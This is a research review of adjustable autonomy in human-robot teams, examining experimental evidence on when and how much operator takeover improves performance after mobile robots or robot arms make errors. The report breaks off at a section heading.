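# Adjustable autonomy in human-robot teams and the evidence on human takeover when the robot errs

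## What is adjustable autonomy, and what counts as a takeover at the error?

Adjustable autonomy, also called variable or sliding autonomy, is a robot design in which the share of work done by the robot's software can change during a task. A person may drive the robot remotely with a joystick (teleoperation) for part of a mission, and the robot may plan and drive its own route for the rest. This is most useful in places that are unsafe for people and too difficult for robots to handle alone yet, such as collapsed buildings, caves and nuclear plants.

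A tracked search robot exploring a tunnel by itself might stop in a passage barely wider than its body. Its remote operator, who has a partial map and the view from the robot's camera, can try to steer it through with a joystick, click a point on the map beyond the gap and let the robot drive there, or wait, because robots of this kind sometimes free themselves. Something similar happened in field missions that Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) ran in Brisbane, reported in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*. They used robots from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in searching tunnels and caves. The robots running without an operator got stuck where an extra obstacle had narrowed the course, but on the matching run an operator intervened and the team got past. One of the operators later said the right approach was to watch the robot in narrow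 gaps, "taking over when necessary", and otherwise leave it alone.

### Levels of autonomy

The idea that automation comes in degrees goes back at least to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The ten-step scale that grew out of this work starts with a person who does everything and ends with a computer that decides everything and ignores the person. In between, the computer offers options, recommends one, acts once the person approves, acts unless the person vetoes in time, or acts first and reports afterwards.

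A single number on such a scale hides how autonomy varies across a robot's tasks. A robot may avoid obstacles by itself while a person picks every destination, and its "level" then averages the two. In *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) reviewed how researchers use the word "autonomy" and identified six distinct forms. Experimenters tend to use simpler definitions. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) define the level of autonomy as the degree to which the robot makes its own decisions. Their robots have two levels, teleoperation and an autonomy mode in which the operator clicks a goal on the map and the robot drives there.

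Why would anyone want to move between levels during a task? Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001), in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, gave an early answer with a system of five levels. Apart from a dormant setting, these were:

- full autonomy, in which the robot wanders and maps and accepts no human input;
- goal-biased autonomy, in which a person marks regions of interest or danger and the robot weighs them along with everything else;
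- waypoints, which are points on the map that the operator gives the robot to drive to, together with arrows that nudge its direction;
- an assisted form of teleoperation.

Their argument is based on neglect, roughly how long the operator's attention has been elsewhere. A teleoperated robot can be very effective while someone attends to it, but its effectiveness drops sharply as soon as they look away. A fully autonomous robot achieves less, but its performance doesn't drop however long the operator ignores it. A robot following waypoints does well until the waypoints run out. The right level of autonomy would therefore depend on how much attention the operator can spare, and should change as that changes from minute to minute. Goodrich and colleagues drew their curves of effectiveness against neglect from reasoning, using a subjective scale for effectiveness, and were still planning their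 experiments, so the curves explain why switching levels might help but aren't evidence that it does.

### Trading control and sharing it

A person and a robot's software can either trade control or share it. When they trade control, only one has it at a time, so the robot may drive, then the operator, then the robot again. When they share control, both act on the same motion at once and the system blends their inputs.

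Goodrich and colleagues built an assisted teleoperation system in which the operator and the robot share control. The robot treats a push on the joystick as a desired direction and weighs it against its estimate of the risk, so an operator cannot easily drive into a wall. If the operator keeps pushing for long enough, however, the robot does go in that direction. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang and Arkin, 2015) describes another system, in which the operator and the robot both exert force on a joystick and the robot moves according to the net force. Chiou and colleagues treat this kind of sharing as a separate level of autonomy because the blending happens within one mode, without any switching.

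In this report, a takeover is a trade of control in which the operator starts controlling the robot directly. It is one kind of intervention, which is any operator input that changes what an autonomous robot is doing. Placing one waypoint is an intervention but not a takeover, because the robot still does the driving. Evidence about placing waypoints therefore does not necessarily apply to joystick control. A takeover also has mechanical problems that placing a waypoint avoids. For example, if a robot arm copies the position of a hand controller, the two may be in different positions when the operator grabs the controller, and the system has to correct the mismatch before the operator can take over smoothly.

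### Who may change the level

In the 2001 system, only the operator could change the level of autonomy. Zieba, Polet and colleagues (2009), in *Resilience of a human-robot system using adjustable autonomy and human-robot collaborative control*, object that when the level should change because the operator is neglecting the robot, the operator may be busy or lack the information to change it. They prefer a definition that lets the human, the robot or another system adjust the level while the robot is operating.

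There are three arrangements for who may change the robot's level of autonomy. Under human-initiative control, only the operator may change it. Under robot-initiative control, only the robot's software may. Under mixed-initiative control, both may, so each can undo the other's latest change.

The term "mixed-initiative" came to robotics from research on conversational computer programs, and roboticists have used it loosely. Jiang and Arkin define mixed-initiative interaction as a strategy in which humans and robots opportunistically seize initiative from each other, or give it up, during a mission. An initiative is any element of the mission, from low-level motor control to the choice of goals, and it counts as mixed only if each party has the authority to take it. They classify systems along three dimensions.

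*Span* is how much of the mission either party may seize from the other. Jiang and Arkin measure it by counting how many of three parts of the mission (setting goals, planning and execution) can be seized. If none can, the system is "disjoint"; if one, two or three can, it is slightly, mostly or significantly joint, respectively.

*Reasoning capacity* describes how the robot decides when to take or give up control. A reactive system responds directly to a sensor reading, such as one showing an obstacle ahead. A deliberative system weighs benefits and drawbacks using a model of the task, the surroundings or the operator. A hybrid system does both.

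*Hand-off coordination* covers how control passes between human and robot. They may announce the change, anticipate each other without a word, vary their method with the situation, or not coordinate. Jiang and Arkin draw on research on hospitals, where errors in handing over patients have contributed to preventable deaths, and regard the hand-off between human and robot as a similar weak point.

By Jiang and Arkin's standard, much of the work called mixed-initiative was not. Eight of the sixteen systems in their survey were disjoint. In one of these, a team of search robots explored by themselves, but an operator could redirect or teleoperate any of them at will, and the robots had no authority to take control back. This is human-initiative control, which is worth studying but is not mixed-initiative. The operator at the narrow passage has the same kind of control if the robot cannot overrule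 the joystick.

The categories are applied a little loosely in practice. Chiou and colleagues rate their system as mostly joint because the operator and the software can each take over navigation and switch the robot between teleoperation and autonomy. Switching the level of autonomy is not one of Jiang and Arkin's three phases of a mission, so the label probably slightly overstates how joint the system is.

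### Two meanings of "at the error"

"Takeover at the error" can refer to a time or to a place in the task. In the first sense, the operator takes control when a failure appears, rather than on a fixed schedule or from the start. This requires a definition of when a failure begins. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied people supervising a simulated robot in tunnels. They set the reference moment at 10 seconds after the robot got stuck at a planned trouble spot, so they could measure how many seconds early or late each person intervened. The scenario designer chose the 10-second threshold, and another designer might have chosen 5 or 30. One participant used a looser rule, waiting 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes recovered on its own in that time.

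If "at the error" refers to a place, the person corrects the robot at the level where the mistake lies. Zieba and colleagues distinguish a strategic level (long-term goals), a tactical level (sub-goals) and an operational level (the means of achieving the sub-goals). A robot that sets off down the wrong tunnel has made a tactical mistake, which can be fixed with a new waypoint. A robot that has picked the right tunnel but jammed a track against a rock has an operational problem, and may need someone to drive it. Similarly, a robot arm can choose the wrong object, which makes the whole action wrong, or reach for the right object along a bad path, which makes only the motion wrong.

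The two readings can give different answers. In one of the tunnel maps, the robot hesitates at an intersection, makes a U-turn and gets stuck at a dead end. An operator who waits until the robot is at a standstill is on time by the clock, but the robot made the choice that led there earlier. Taking the joystick frees the robot but doesn't address why it entered the dead end.

### Kinds of robot error

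A standstill, in which the robot stops or pushes against something without moving, is the easiest failure to see from a control desk. Slow or repeated progress is less obvious because the robot is still active. It may hesitate at a junction or drive back over ground it has already mapped. A wrong action can look normal to an observer. In another of the maps that Jiang and colleagues used, for example, the robot heads for a long tunnel it has already explored instead of a shorter, unexplored one.

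Sensing failures often underlie the others. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026), in *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, list unexpected collisions, failed or incorrect grasps and misidentified objects as errors that may occur in almost any task, and show that a single error can have many causes. A bad grasp of a sharp object, for example, may come from poor light, a blocked camera, drift in the arm's position, a failing motor or a human mistake. The cause affects what a takeover can do. A small correction may be enough for drift from sensor noise, but a failed motor needs repair whoever is in control.

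Their main example is the nuclear glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material. To illustrate the value of recovery, they calculate that if 5% of attempts fail and 5% of recoveries fail, only 0.25% of tasks (0.05 × 0.05) end in failure. This calculation assumes that recoveries fail independently of first attempts. Gloveboxes tend to have small or clouded windows, which hamper both cameras and human operators. If the robot missed its grasp because the view was bad, a person looking through the same window is less likely than average to correct the error.

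### Measures and experimental terms

Completion time and collisions are the usual measures in navigation tasks. They are best considered together because an operator can save time by driving recklessly. In search tasks, the usual measure is the area explored. Robinson and colleagues recorded the unique ground covered separately from the total distance travelled, which is useful because a robot can travel far without covering new ground.

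Other measures concern the operator. Researchers can give the operator a secondary task, unrelated to the robot, to measure how much attention the robot leaves free. Goodrich and colleagues planned to have people repeatedly subtract seven, starting from 3653, while steering a robot. Chiou and colleagues used puzzles that required mentally rotating three-dimensional objects. NASA-TLX is a standard questionnaire in which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, along with their effort, frustration and performance. Higher scores mean more perceived workload, which may not match actual performance.

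In a within-subjects experiment, each participant works under every condition, so differences in skill between participants don't favor one condition. Participants also learn and tire as they go, so experimenters counterbalance the order by starting some participants with one condition and some with another. Robinson and colleagues did not counterbalance. Their operator-assisted mission always came first in a session, so the person confirming the robots' finds on the autonomous run had already searched the same course. Experimenters usually call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05, which means that a difference at least that large would occur less than one time in twenty if the conditions were really equal.

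### Compared with what?

The effect of a takeover is the difference between what happened with it and what the robot would have done alone, and nobody can observe both on the same run. Suppose the operator at the narrow passage takes the joystick and gets the robot through in thirty seconds. If the robot would have freed itself in twenty, the takeover added ten seconds and used some of the operator's attention. If it would have stayed stuck until its battery died, the takeover saved the mission.

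Counting the robot errors that an operator fixes does not show whether the robot needed help. Zieba and colleagues propose a team recovery rate, which divides the number of errors corrected by either the human or the robot, whoever made them, by the total number of errors both made. This is a reasonable measure of how often the team recovers, but it counts an operator's fix in full even if the robot was about to correct the error itself. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) comes closer by separating the robot's ability to make progress independently from the exploration progress that follows an intervention. Even then, not all progress that follows an intervention is caused by it.

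A simulator allows a more direct comparison. Jiang and colleagues showed 27 people the same pre-recorded robot runs, so everyone faced an identical situation until they placed a waypoint, at which point the simulation stopped. The researchers later ran it forward from each waypoint and compared the area covered with what the robot covered when left alone. This design limited each person to one intervention per map and ruled out joystick control. One experienced participant who had intervened said that with more patience they might have seen the robot return to the most efficient task by itself.

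Field missions cannot be rerun from the same instant, so the best Robinson and colleagues could do was send robots over the same course with and without an operator's help. Their results on the course with the narrow constriction show the limits of this comparison. In one pair of runs, the robots without an operator got stuck and the assisted team did not. In the other pair, the robots alone covered about as much ground as the team with an operator.

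## Does letting the operator switch modes beat teleoperation or autonomy alone?

Laboratory experiments avoid some of the problems of comparing field missions, and they can test whether a team does better when the operator can switch between teleoperation and autonomy than when the mode is fixed. In the clearest such test, 23 people drove a robot through a simulated maze in 2016. They took 3.7% less time when they could switch modes than when they had only the joystick, and 14.5% less than when the robot drove itself. Taking over from a failing robot explains only part of the time saved, and how much it explains can't be determined from this experiment.

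### Early studies at Idaho National Laboratory

Much of the earlier evidence comes from Idaho National Laboratory, where researchers developed search robots with several levels of autonomy in the 2000s. Bruemmer, Few and colleagues (2005), in *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control*, describe four of these levels. In tele mode, the person controls every movement. Safe mode works the same way, except that the robot stops itself before it hits something. In shared mode, the robot finds its own way and the person can redirect it. In autonomous mode, the person only assigns tasks, such as patrolling or searching a region.

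Operators of this system could normally switch among all four modes during a task, but each participant in the experiments had just one. At a science exposition, 107 visitors aged 3 to 78 (mean age 14) each had 60 seconds, and no practice, to find five objects in an arena of office dividers and pylons. Those in shared mode found 2.87 objects on average and those in safe mode found 2.35. A later experiment used 20 teams of six, mostly high-school students, who divided up the driving, navigation and camera work while they looked for three mannequins. Letting the robot drive cut the average time by 27%, from 641.1 seconds in safe mode to 466.8 in shared mode. Teams in shared mode also made fewer navigational errors (16.8 against 25.1), which the researchers measured by counting how often the joystick vibrated to resist a blocked movement.

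This is decent evidence that the robot drove better than people who had never driven it before, but much weaker evidence about intervention. In shared mode, the robot gave way temporarily whenever someone moved the joystick. No comparison group had the robot drive without letting people interrupt it, so we can't tell whether the interruptions helped. They may sometimes have hurt. In a preliminary experiment, the robot had started a routine for getting unstuck without asking, and the video showed operators and robot fighting for control. Bruemmer and colleagues changed the software so that the robot asked permission first.

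One Idaho study did involve switching. In *Evaluation of supervisory vs. peer-peer interaction with human-robot teams*, Marble, Bruemmer and colleagues (2004) told participants to change the level of autonomy to improve their navigation and search. But as Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) point out in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, it was a usability study of how people used each level. The participants' extra task was optional, so it didn't reliably distract them from driving, and the researchers did not degrade the robot's performance in a controlled way. Chiou (2017) notes in a doctoral thesis, *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation*, that many operators in the study overrode the robot when it was acting correctly, because they wrongly believed it wasn't making progress towards the goal.

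The Idaho group later turned to specialists. Bruemmer, Nielsen and Gertman (2008), in *How Training and Experience Affect the Benefits of Autonomy*, asked 18 of them to find two radioactive sources in an abandoned building. Seven were bomb-disposal personnel who had used the same model of robot in the field, six had dirty-bomb training but no robot experience, and five were nuclear engineers with neither. Each person worked under three arrangements:

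- a joystick with live video;
- a joystick with a map that the robot built as it went;
- "target mode", in which the person moved an icon around the map and the robot planned a path to it.

Average scores for locating the sources rose from 14.2 to 15.5 to 17.7 across the three arrangements, on a scale where 18 to 20 counted as excellent. The people who knew the task but not the robot improved most, from 10.2 with the joystick and video to 17.8 in target mode. Completion times did not differ significantly.

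Target mode had a kind of adjustable autonomy, because the robot did more of the planning when the icon was further away. But participants could not switch from the icon to the joystick partway through, so this experiment did not test switching modes either. Some of the improvement may also have come from the display, because people in target mode saw the map from above, while those with the joystick and map saw it from just behind the robot.

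Nielsen, Few and Athey (2008) reanalysed the timing data in *Using Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction to Bound Performance in a Search Task* because they suspected that differences in search style had hidden an effect. Three researchers used plots of the robot's path to classify 43 runs. They labelled 18 swift and 20 meticulous, and the analysis left out the other five. Swift searchers took about 700 seconds regardless of the controls. Meticulous searchers averaged 1,305 seconds with joystick and video and 882 in target mode, a drop of 32%. Target mode also narrowed the range of times from 8–30 minutes to 8–18 minutes. Nielsen and colleagues call this a 70% reduction in spread, though the rounded figures give about 55%.

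This account is plausible, but it depends on sorting runs by how people searched during them. If the joystick itself led some people to search more slowly and thoroughly, comparing only the meticulous runs is not a fair test of the controls. The paper also reports p-values for swift against meticulous searching, but not for the 32% difference between modes.

Chiou and colleagues also criticized several of the Idaho studies for having no standard training. One was *I call shotgun!*, a 2004 paper in which more than 100 novices used the robot for a search and detection task. In another study, from 2006, the robot's speed limit differed between conditions, so a shorter time in one mode is weak evidence about whether the human or the robot should drive.

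### The 2015 pilot

Chiou's group at the University of Birmingham tried to do better, but their first attempt went badly. They used a real wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner in a maze of about 6.4 by 6 metres, and divided 28 people into four groups. Two groups drove by joystick while watching for a white dot that appeared on the screen rarely for one group and often for the other. The other two groups gave the robot destinations on a map, one with normal laser readings and the other with artificial noise added to them.

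Participants in the pilot study could not switch modes at will. The autonomy groups could use the joystick only when necessary, for example to free a robot stuck in a corner, and then had to return control immediately. The study could therefore compare the two modes under strain but not test switching between them.

Noisy readings more than doubled the robot's average time, from 517.7 seconds to 1,153.8. The distraction had little effect. Joystick drivers took 283.2 seconds when the dots were rare and 313.5 when they were frequent, a difference that was not significant, and they reacted slightly faster to the frequent dots. Pressing a button was too easy to be a serious distraction.

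The pilot's results also varied widely from run to run. Without added noise, the joystick drivers finished nearly four minutes sooner than the robot (283.2 seconds against 517.7), but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). The mean number of collisions ranged from 2.7 to 7.6 across the groups, also without a significant difference. Chiou attributes this to small groups and many uncontrolled differences. Each participant used only one mode, so a group could be slow because it happened to include slow drivers. People also explored the unknown maze in different ways, and the same narrow passage might stop the robot on one run and not on the next.

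### The 2016 maze experiment

For the next experiment, Chiou and colleagues moved the task into a simulator, where daylight and battery charge could not change the video or the robot's top speed. Participants drove the single route through an 11 by 13.5 metre maze from end to end and back. Everyone received the same complete map in advance.

The maze had two trouble zones, which did not overlap. In one, software added random noise to the robot's laser readings, with larger errors at longer distances. The robot used the laser to work out where it was and to avoid obstacles, so the noise disrupted both. In the other zone, the operator had to work through ten cards, each showing two three-dimensional objects, and say whether the objects were identical or mirror images. The pilot study had lacked a distraction this hard. The robot crossed each zone twice per run, on the way out and on the way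 back.

Each participant drove the maze once by teleoperation, once in autonomy mode and once under human-initiative control, which let them switch between the other two modes with a button. The researchers counterbalanced the order across all six possibilities. They recruited 24 people, enough to balance the orders exactly, but technical problems left usable data from 23.

Before the experiment, participants had to complete a training course once in each mode, within a time limit and without a collision, while dealing with both the noise and the cards. For the real runs, they were told to give the cards priority and to drive at the same time only if they could. This was necessary because in earlier trials, people who were asked simply to do their best at both tasks either ignored the cards or answered at random so they could keep driving.

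The means were as follows. Lower is better in every row.

| Measure | Human-initiative | Teleoperation | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time (seconds) | 413.6 | 429.6 | 483.9 |
| Collisions per run | 0.57 | 2.43 | 0.61 |
| Score (time plus 10 seconds per collision) | 419.2 | 453.9 | 490.0 |
| Perceived workload (NASA-TLX) | 41.4 | 47.8 | 35.2 |
| Time for one set of cards (seconds) | 39.3 | 41.7 | 39.5 |

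Being able to switch modes saved 16 seconds (3.7%) compared with teleoperation and 70.3 seconds (14.5%) compared with autonomy. It also kept collisions about as rare as under autonomy. Over all 23 runs, the means correspond to totals of 13 collisions with switching, 14 with autonomy and 56 with teleoperation.

The score combines speed and safety by adding 10 seconds to the completion time for each collision, an idea borrowed from the RoboCup robot competitions. Teleoperation scored 429.6 + 24.3 = 453.9, autonomy scored 483.9 + 6.1 = 490.0, and human-initiative control scored 413.6 + 5.7 = 419.3 (published as 419.2 because of rounding). On this measure, switching beat teleoperation by 7.6% and autonomy by 14.4%.

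Human-initiative control's lead over teleoperation depends heavily on the 10-second penalty for each collision. Of the 34.7 seconds between the two scores, 16 are time saved and the rest is collision penalty. Human-initiative control had the lowest mean on both time and collisions, so it ranks first whatever the penalty. Teleoperation beats autonomy only if the penalty is less than about 30 seconds, and in a nuclear plant a collision could easily justify a larger one.

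Participants found switching significantly harder work than autonomy and significantly easier than teleoperation. The mode did not significantly affect their speed or accuracy on the card task, but they were slower whenever they also had a robot to look after. Without a robot, a set of cards took them 33.2 seconds.

In driving, switching modes beat autonomy on time and score, and beat teleoperation on collisions and score, all with p below 0.01. The 16-second saving over teleoperation is less certain. It is less than half a standard deviation, and Chiou and colleagues report it only as p below 0.05, from a pairwise test that does not correct for multiple comparisons. With three modes, the lack of correction matters less than it might seem, because they compared pairs only after an overall test had found a difference. This procedure limits false positives for any single measure, but not across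 all six measures they analysed. A standard correction for three comparisons would require p below about 0.017, and the published figures don't show whether the 16-second saving meets that threshold.

### How the operators gained from switching

Each fixed mode did badly in one part of the maze. In the noisy zone, the robot under autonomy could lose track of its position or stop. An operator who could switch modes could then take the joystick and steer by the camera, which the noise did not affect. In the card zone, operators with only a joystick had to stop or drive while distracted. Recordings showed that most of the teleoperation collisions happened there, among people who tried to drive and answer at the same time. An operator who could switch modes could click a destination and let the robot drive until the cards were finished.

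In the human-initiative runs, people had the robot in autonomy 62.7% of the time on average and switched modes 9.78 times per run. Four switches would have been enough to take manual control for both crossings of the noisy zone and return to autonomy after each. One participant switched 37 times, often to steer the robot around corners it could have managed alone. Chiou attributes much of the extra switching to personal preference.

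Chiou reports no correlation between the number of switches and completion time, but gives the coefficient as −0.43. With 23 people, a correlation that strong is significant (p is about 0.04), so either the coefficient or the reported lack of correlation must be wrong. If the coefficient is right, people who switched more tended to finish sooner. That wouldn't show that switching made them faster, since skilled operators might simply switch more. The share of time spent in autonomy had essentially no relation to completion time (r = 0.012).

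### How much of the gain came from takeover at the error?

In the maze experiment, the human-initiative runs were 16 seconds faster than teleoperation and had fewer collisions because operators could hand control to the robot, presumably mostly while they were busy with the cards. People in the teleoperation runs already had the joystick the whole time, and the human-initiative runs added the option to put it down. This comparison is a good argument for adjustable autonomy, but it isn't evidence about a person stepping in when the robot fails.

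Any benefit from takeover must show up in the comparison with autonomy, where the human-initiative runs added free use of the joystick. That gap is the larger one, at 70.3 seconds, and the noisy zone probably accounts for much of it. Some of it may just reflect people driving faster than this particular robot, since participants could also use the joystick where the robot was working normally, and joystick drivers in the pilot were much faster than the robot even without added noise. Time in autonomy showed no relation to completion time, which counts against this explanation, but 23 people are too few to rule it out.

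The experiment supports letting operators both take over and hand back control, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from taking over when the robot erred. Chiou and colleagues did not report times for each zone, which would have helped separate the two kinds of switch. Running the maze once with only the noise and once with only the cards would have separated them more cleanly.

The autonomy runs also included some takeovers. If the robot became badly stuck, for example in a corner, the experimenter told the participant to free it briefly with the joystick. This made autonomy look better than it would have with no human help, since a robot that stays stuck never finishes. The 14.5% is therefore roughly the difference between letting operators step in whenever they like and having them step in only as a last resort, on instruction. No count of these rescues has been published,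 so it is hard to say how much time they saved.

A more serious limitation for real missions is that the operator never had to do the card task while the robot's laser was noisy. One capable driver was always available, and the operator only had to choose the right one. An operator who is talking to a team leader when the robot loses its position has a harder problem, because they must first notice that the robot is lost. The maze experiment did not test that situation.

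The noise was also fairly predictable. It appeared in the same place on the way out and on the way back in all three runs, and participants had already encountered it in training. By the later runs, an attentive operator could have taken the joystick before the robot showed any sign of trouble. Taking over early may well be good practice, but it is not a response to an error, and a real robot seldom fails at a spot known in advance.

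The result was also, in a sense, partly built into the experiment. Chiou concluded from the pilot that experiments of this kind should use tasks that require both modes, with some stretches the robot cannot manage alone. This is a reasonable way to study switching, but in a maze designed like that, someone who switches sensibly is almost bound to beat someone who can't switch. It was uncertain whether people would switch sensibly, and whether the benefit would outweigh the effort of deciding and pressing the button. The 2016 participants did well on both counts, which is the useful finding. The percentages don't transfer to other settings. With heavier noise, the gain over autonomy would probably have been larger, and with easier cards, the gain over teleoperation would probably have been smaller. In a maze with no noise or cards, switching might not have helped at all.

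The operators' training also limits how far the result applies. Everyone in the maze experiment had passed a test in all three modes, and Chiou and colleagues say that operators switch efficiently given sufficient training. But people can keep improving well after passing a test. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) cites a study in which people steering a remote robot through a gap were still improving after an hour of practice, with no sign of levelling off. Counterbalancing does not show how large the gain from switching modes would be for an expert, who might crash less with the joystick and so have less reason to hand over control, or for a novice, who might take over from a robot that was doing fine.

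Chiou and colleagues later found the advantage over teleoperation again with a real robot in a more realistic building search, so it does not seem to be an artefact of the simulator.

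## Does takeover help when a robot arm or an assembly team makes a mistake?

In the maze, noise made the robot drive badly for a stretch, so it was hard to tell exactly when the error began or how much it hurt performance. Mistakes in manipulation (handling objects) are usually easier to identify. For example, a gripper closes on nothing, or it picks up a red block instead of a green one. The work often stops until someone corrects the mistake, so manipulation is a clearer test of whether a takeover helps.

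*Recova* (2026), a study of robots that correct their own failures, gives some idea of how much of a task a single mistake can block. Switching on the robot's recovery skills raised its average success rate from 77.5% to 87.5%. The gains were largest, at 15 percentage points each, in stacking rings and packing a pencil box, where one misplaced piece gets in the way of the rest. Two tasks with mahjong tiles gained only 5 points, but the robot already succeeded at least 80% of the time on them, so it had less room to improve.

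In most experiments, having a person correct the mistake helped. But the experiments were small, and how much of the task the person should take over depends on the mistake.

### The Carnegie Mellon assembly team

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University spent several years studying this problem with a team of three robots, as a rough model of construction in space. In *Preliminary Results in Sliding Autonomy for Assembly by Coordinated Teams*, Brookshire, Singh and Simmons (2004) had the robots dock both ends of a hanging beam. The operator could step in at any time, especially when the robots were stuck.

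Sellner, Heger and colleagues (2006), in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, gave the team the harder job of building a square from four beams and four connectors. The connectors stood on casters and rolled away if pushed, so a crane held each one still while a mobile robot with an arm inserted the beam. A third robot, the Roving Eye, carried the only cameras the team used to locate the parts.

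The software split nearly every job into an action part, which did the work, and a monitoring part, which detected failures and decided when the job was finished. A person could take over either part. In docking, for example, the gap between beam and connector was about the same size as the error in the camera measurements, so the robot could dock the beam but couldn't always detect whether it had succeeded. A person watching the video often could. When the Roving Eye lost sight of a bar code that marked a part, a person could point the camera while the software checked for the bar code.

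The researchers compared robot-initiative control, in which the operator acted only when the software sent a help request, with mixed-initiative control, in which the operator could also intervene without one.

### Predicting who should make the next attempt

Before each job, and again after each failure, the software estimated how long the job would take if the robot made the next attempt and how long if the operator did. It then chose whichever was faster. The estimate for the robot was

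T = p × s + (1 − p) × (f + R)

where p is the robot's chance of success on the next attempt, s is the average length of a successful attempt, f is the average length of a failed one, and R is the expected time still needed after a failure, when the software would choose again. The estimate for an experienced operator had the same form. The software took these figures from past attempts with the same number of preceding failures, because a robot that had just failed was more likely to fail again.

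As a made-up example, suppose the robot succeeds 75% of the time in 60 seconds, a failed attempt takes 120 seconds, and the operator always succeeds in 150. Letting the robot try first takes 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × (120 + 150) = 112.5 seconds on average, which is faster than the operator alone, so the robot goes first. If it fails and its chance of success drops to 40%, a second try would take 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × (120 + 150) = 186 seconds on average, which is slower than the operator alone, so the software calls the operator. On this account, the operator takes over after an error because the robot's next attempt will probably fail too.

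Sellner and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses in this rule. It compared only time, not the cost of the operator's labor, and it could assign one operator several jobs at once. An operator who tried to hand a job back would very likely get it again immediately, because the software would repeat the same calculation. The rule also overstated the speed of whoever took over late. If the robot failed just before the end of a job and the operator finished it in a few seconds, the software recorded a very quick success for the operator.

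### Results of the assembly experiment

Novices were still three times slower than experts after 14 hours of training, so the operators in the experiment were two members of the project. Each did 48 runs in random order, and each run built one side of the square. Twelve of these runs were by teleoperation, 16 under robot-initiative control and 20 under mixed-initiative control. The robots did another 24 runs alone. In the robot-initiative runs, the operator worked on something else with the screens off and returned at an audio cue. In the mixed-initiative runs, the operator watched throughout, with instructions to take over any job they could finish faster than the robots.

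The robots succeeded in 75% of runs when working alone, and operators succeeded in 96% when teleoperating them. Success generally rose with the amount of human involvement. But teleoperation took 729 to 911 seconds per side, compared with 437 to 492 for the robots alone and the two arrangements that mixed robot and human work. It also roughly doubled the workload score compared with the mixed arrangements.

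The success rates correspond to 18 successes in 24 runs for the robots and 23 in 24 for teleoperation. An exact test on those counts gives a p of about 0.1, so even the largest gap in reliability could be due to chance. The average times also leave out failed runs, which favors the robots working alone. If a failed run took as long as a successful one and the robots then had to start that side again, each finished side would take them about 438 / 0.75 = 584 seconds. That is still faster than teleoperation, but in orbit a jammed beam might not allow a second try.

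The two operators' results also differed. One was no more successful under robot-initiative control than the robots were alone. Sellner and colleagues point out that asking for help can raise reliability only if the software detects that it has failed. That operator was also slower on average when free to step in than when waiting for a call, though not significantly so, perhaps because he or she took over jobs that the robots would have finished sooner. The other operator found the calls frustrating and rated the workload of the robot-initiative runs as high.

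Heger and Singh (2006), in *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks*, concluded that the combined team came close to teleoperation in reliability and to full autonomy in speed. A more precise comparison is probably not possible, because the experiment had only two operators, both of whom worked on the project. Simmons, Singh and colleagues (2007), in *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly*, later wrote that operators who only answered calls had a much lower workload than those who watched constantly, but the two operators in the 2006 experiment disagreed about that.

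An operator called away from other work must also find out what went wrong. Sellner and colleagues tested this in a separate study with 32 people, who played a video game between trials and then diagnosed failed dockings from recordings. People answered faster with 5 to 10 seconds of replay than with a still image, even though they had to watch the whole clip before answering. Those lengths gave the fastest answers, but 20 seconds gave the most accurate ones. The measured times covered only the diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis could easily waste more time than a longer replay.

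### Which mistakes are cheap to repair?

*The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li, 2023), a study at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, compared the effects of different mistakes. Thirteen people used a hand-held controller and a video feed to make a robot arm sort three colored objects into matching boxes in a set order. The task had six actions, picking up and placing each object.

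They first did the task in three ways, all without robot errors. Under manual control, the person did everything. Under shared control, the person moved the arm close to the object or box and the robot did the precise grasp or placement. Under supervisory control, the robot did the whole task, and the person approved its choices and could correct them.

| Average without robot errors | Manual | Shared | Supervisory |
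|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time (seconds) | 116 | 83 | 44 |
| Distance the gripper traveled (meters) | 4.5 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Perceived workload (NASA-TLX) | 65 | 37 | 7 |
| Gaze on the relevant areas (% of task) | 71 | 63 | 48 |

The researchers then added one, two or three errors to the six actions under shared and supervisory control. In some trials the errors were at the action level, so the robot went for the wrong object or box. In others they were at the motion level, so it missed the grasp or put the object down off target. The person could undo the action or switch to manual control, but only before confirming the grasp or placement, after which the mistake was permanent. People succeeded in 73 of 78 trials under shared control and 71 of 78 under supervisory control.

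Three action-level errors made the task significantly longer and more physically demanding under both arrangements, while three motion-level errors did so only under supervisory control. At most error frequencies, action-level errors led to more arm travel and physical work than the same number of motion-level errors. Mental workload, which the researchers estimated from pupil size and eye movements, did not change significantly as errors became more frequent.

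Distance probably explains much of this. After a missed grasp, the gripper is already next to the right object and a small movement fixes the problem, whereas after a wrong choice of object, the person may have to drive the arm across the table. The ranking could reverse with different controls. If the person could click the right object, a wrong choice might be easier to fix than a missed grasp, just as a new waypoint can redirect a mobile robot heading for the wrong tunnel.

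Participants' preferences depended on how much effort it took to correct the robot. Twelve of the 13 were more willing to use its autonomy when its errors were at the motion level. Twelve preferred supervisory control when errors were occasional, but when errors were frequent, five preferred supervisory control and five wanted full manual control. Many people let the robot do five or six of the actions and stepped in only to correct it, but some gave up and used its autonomy for just one or two. At most half the actions went wrong, and most participants were experienced video game players, so more people might have chosen manual control if the robot had been worse or the operators less practiced.

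### Correcting one step or taking over the task

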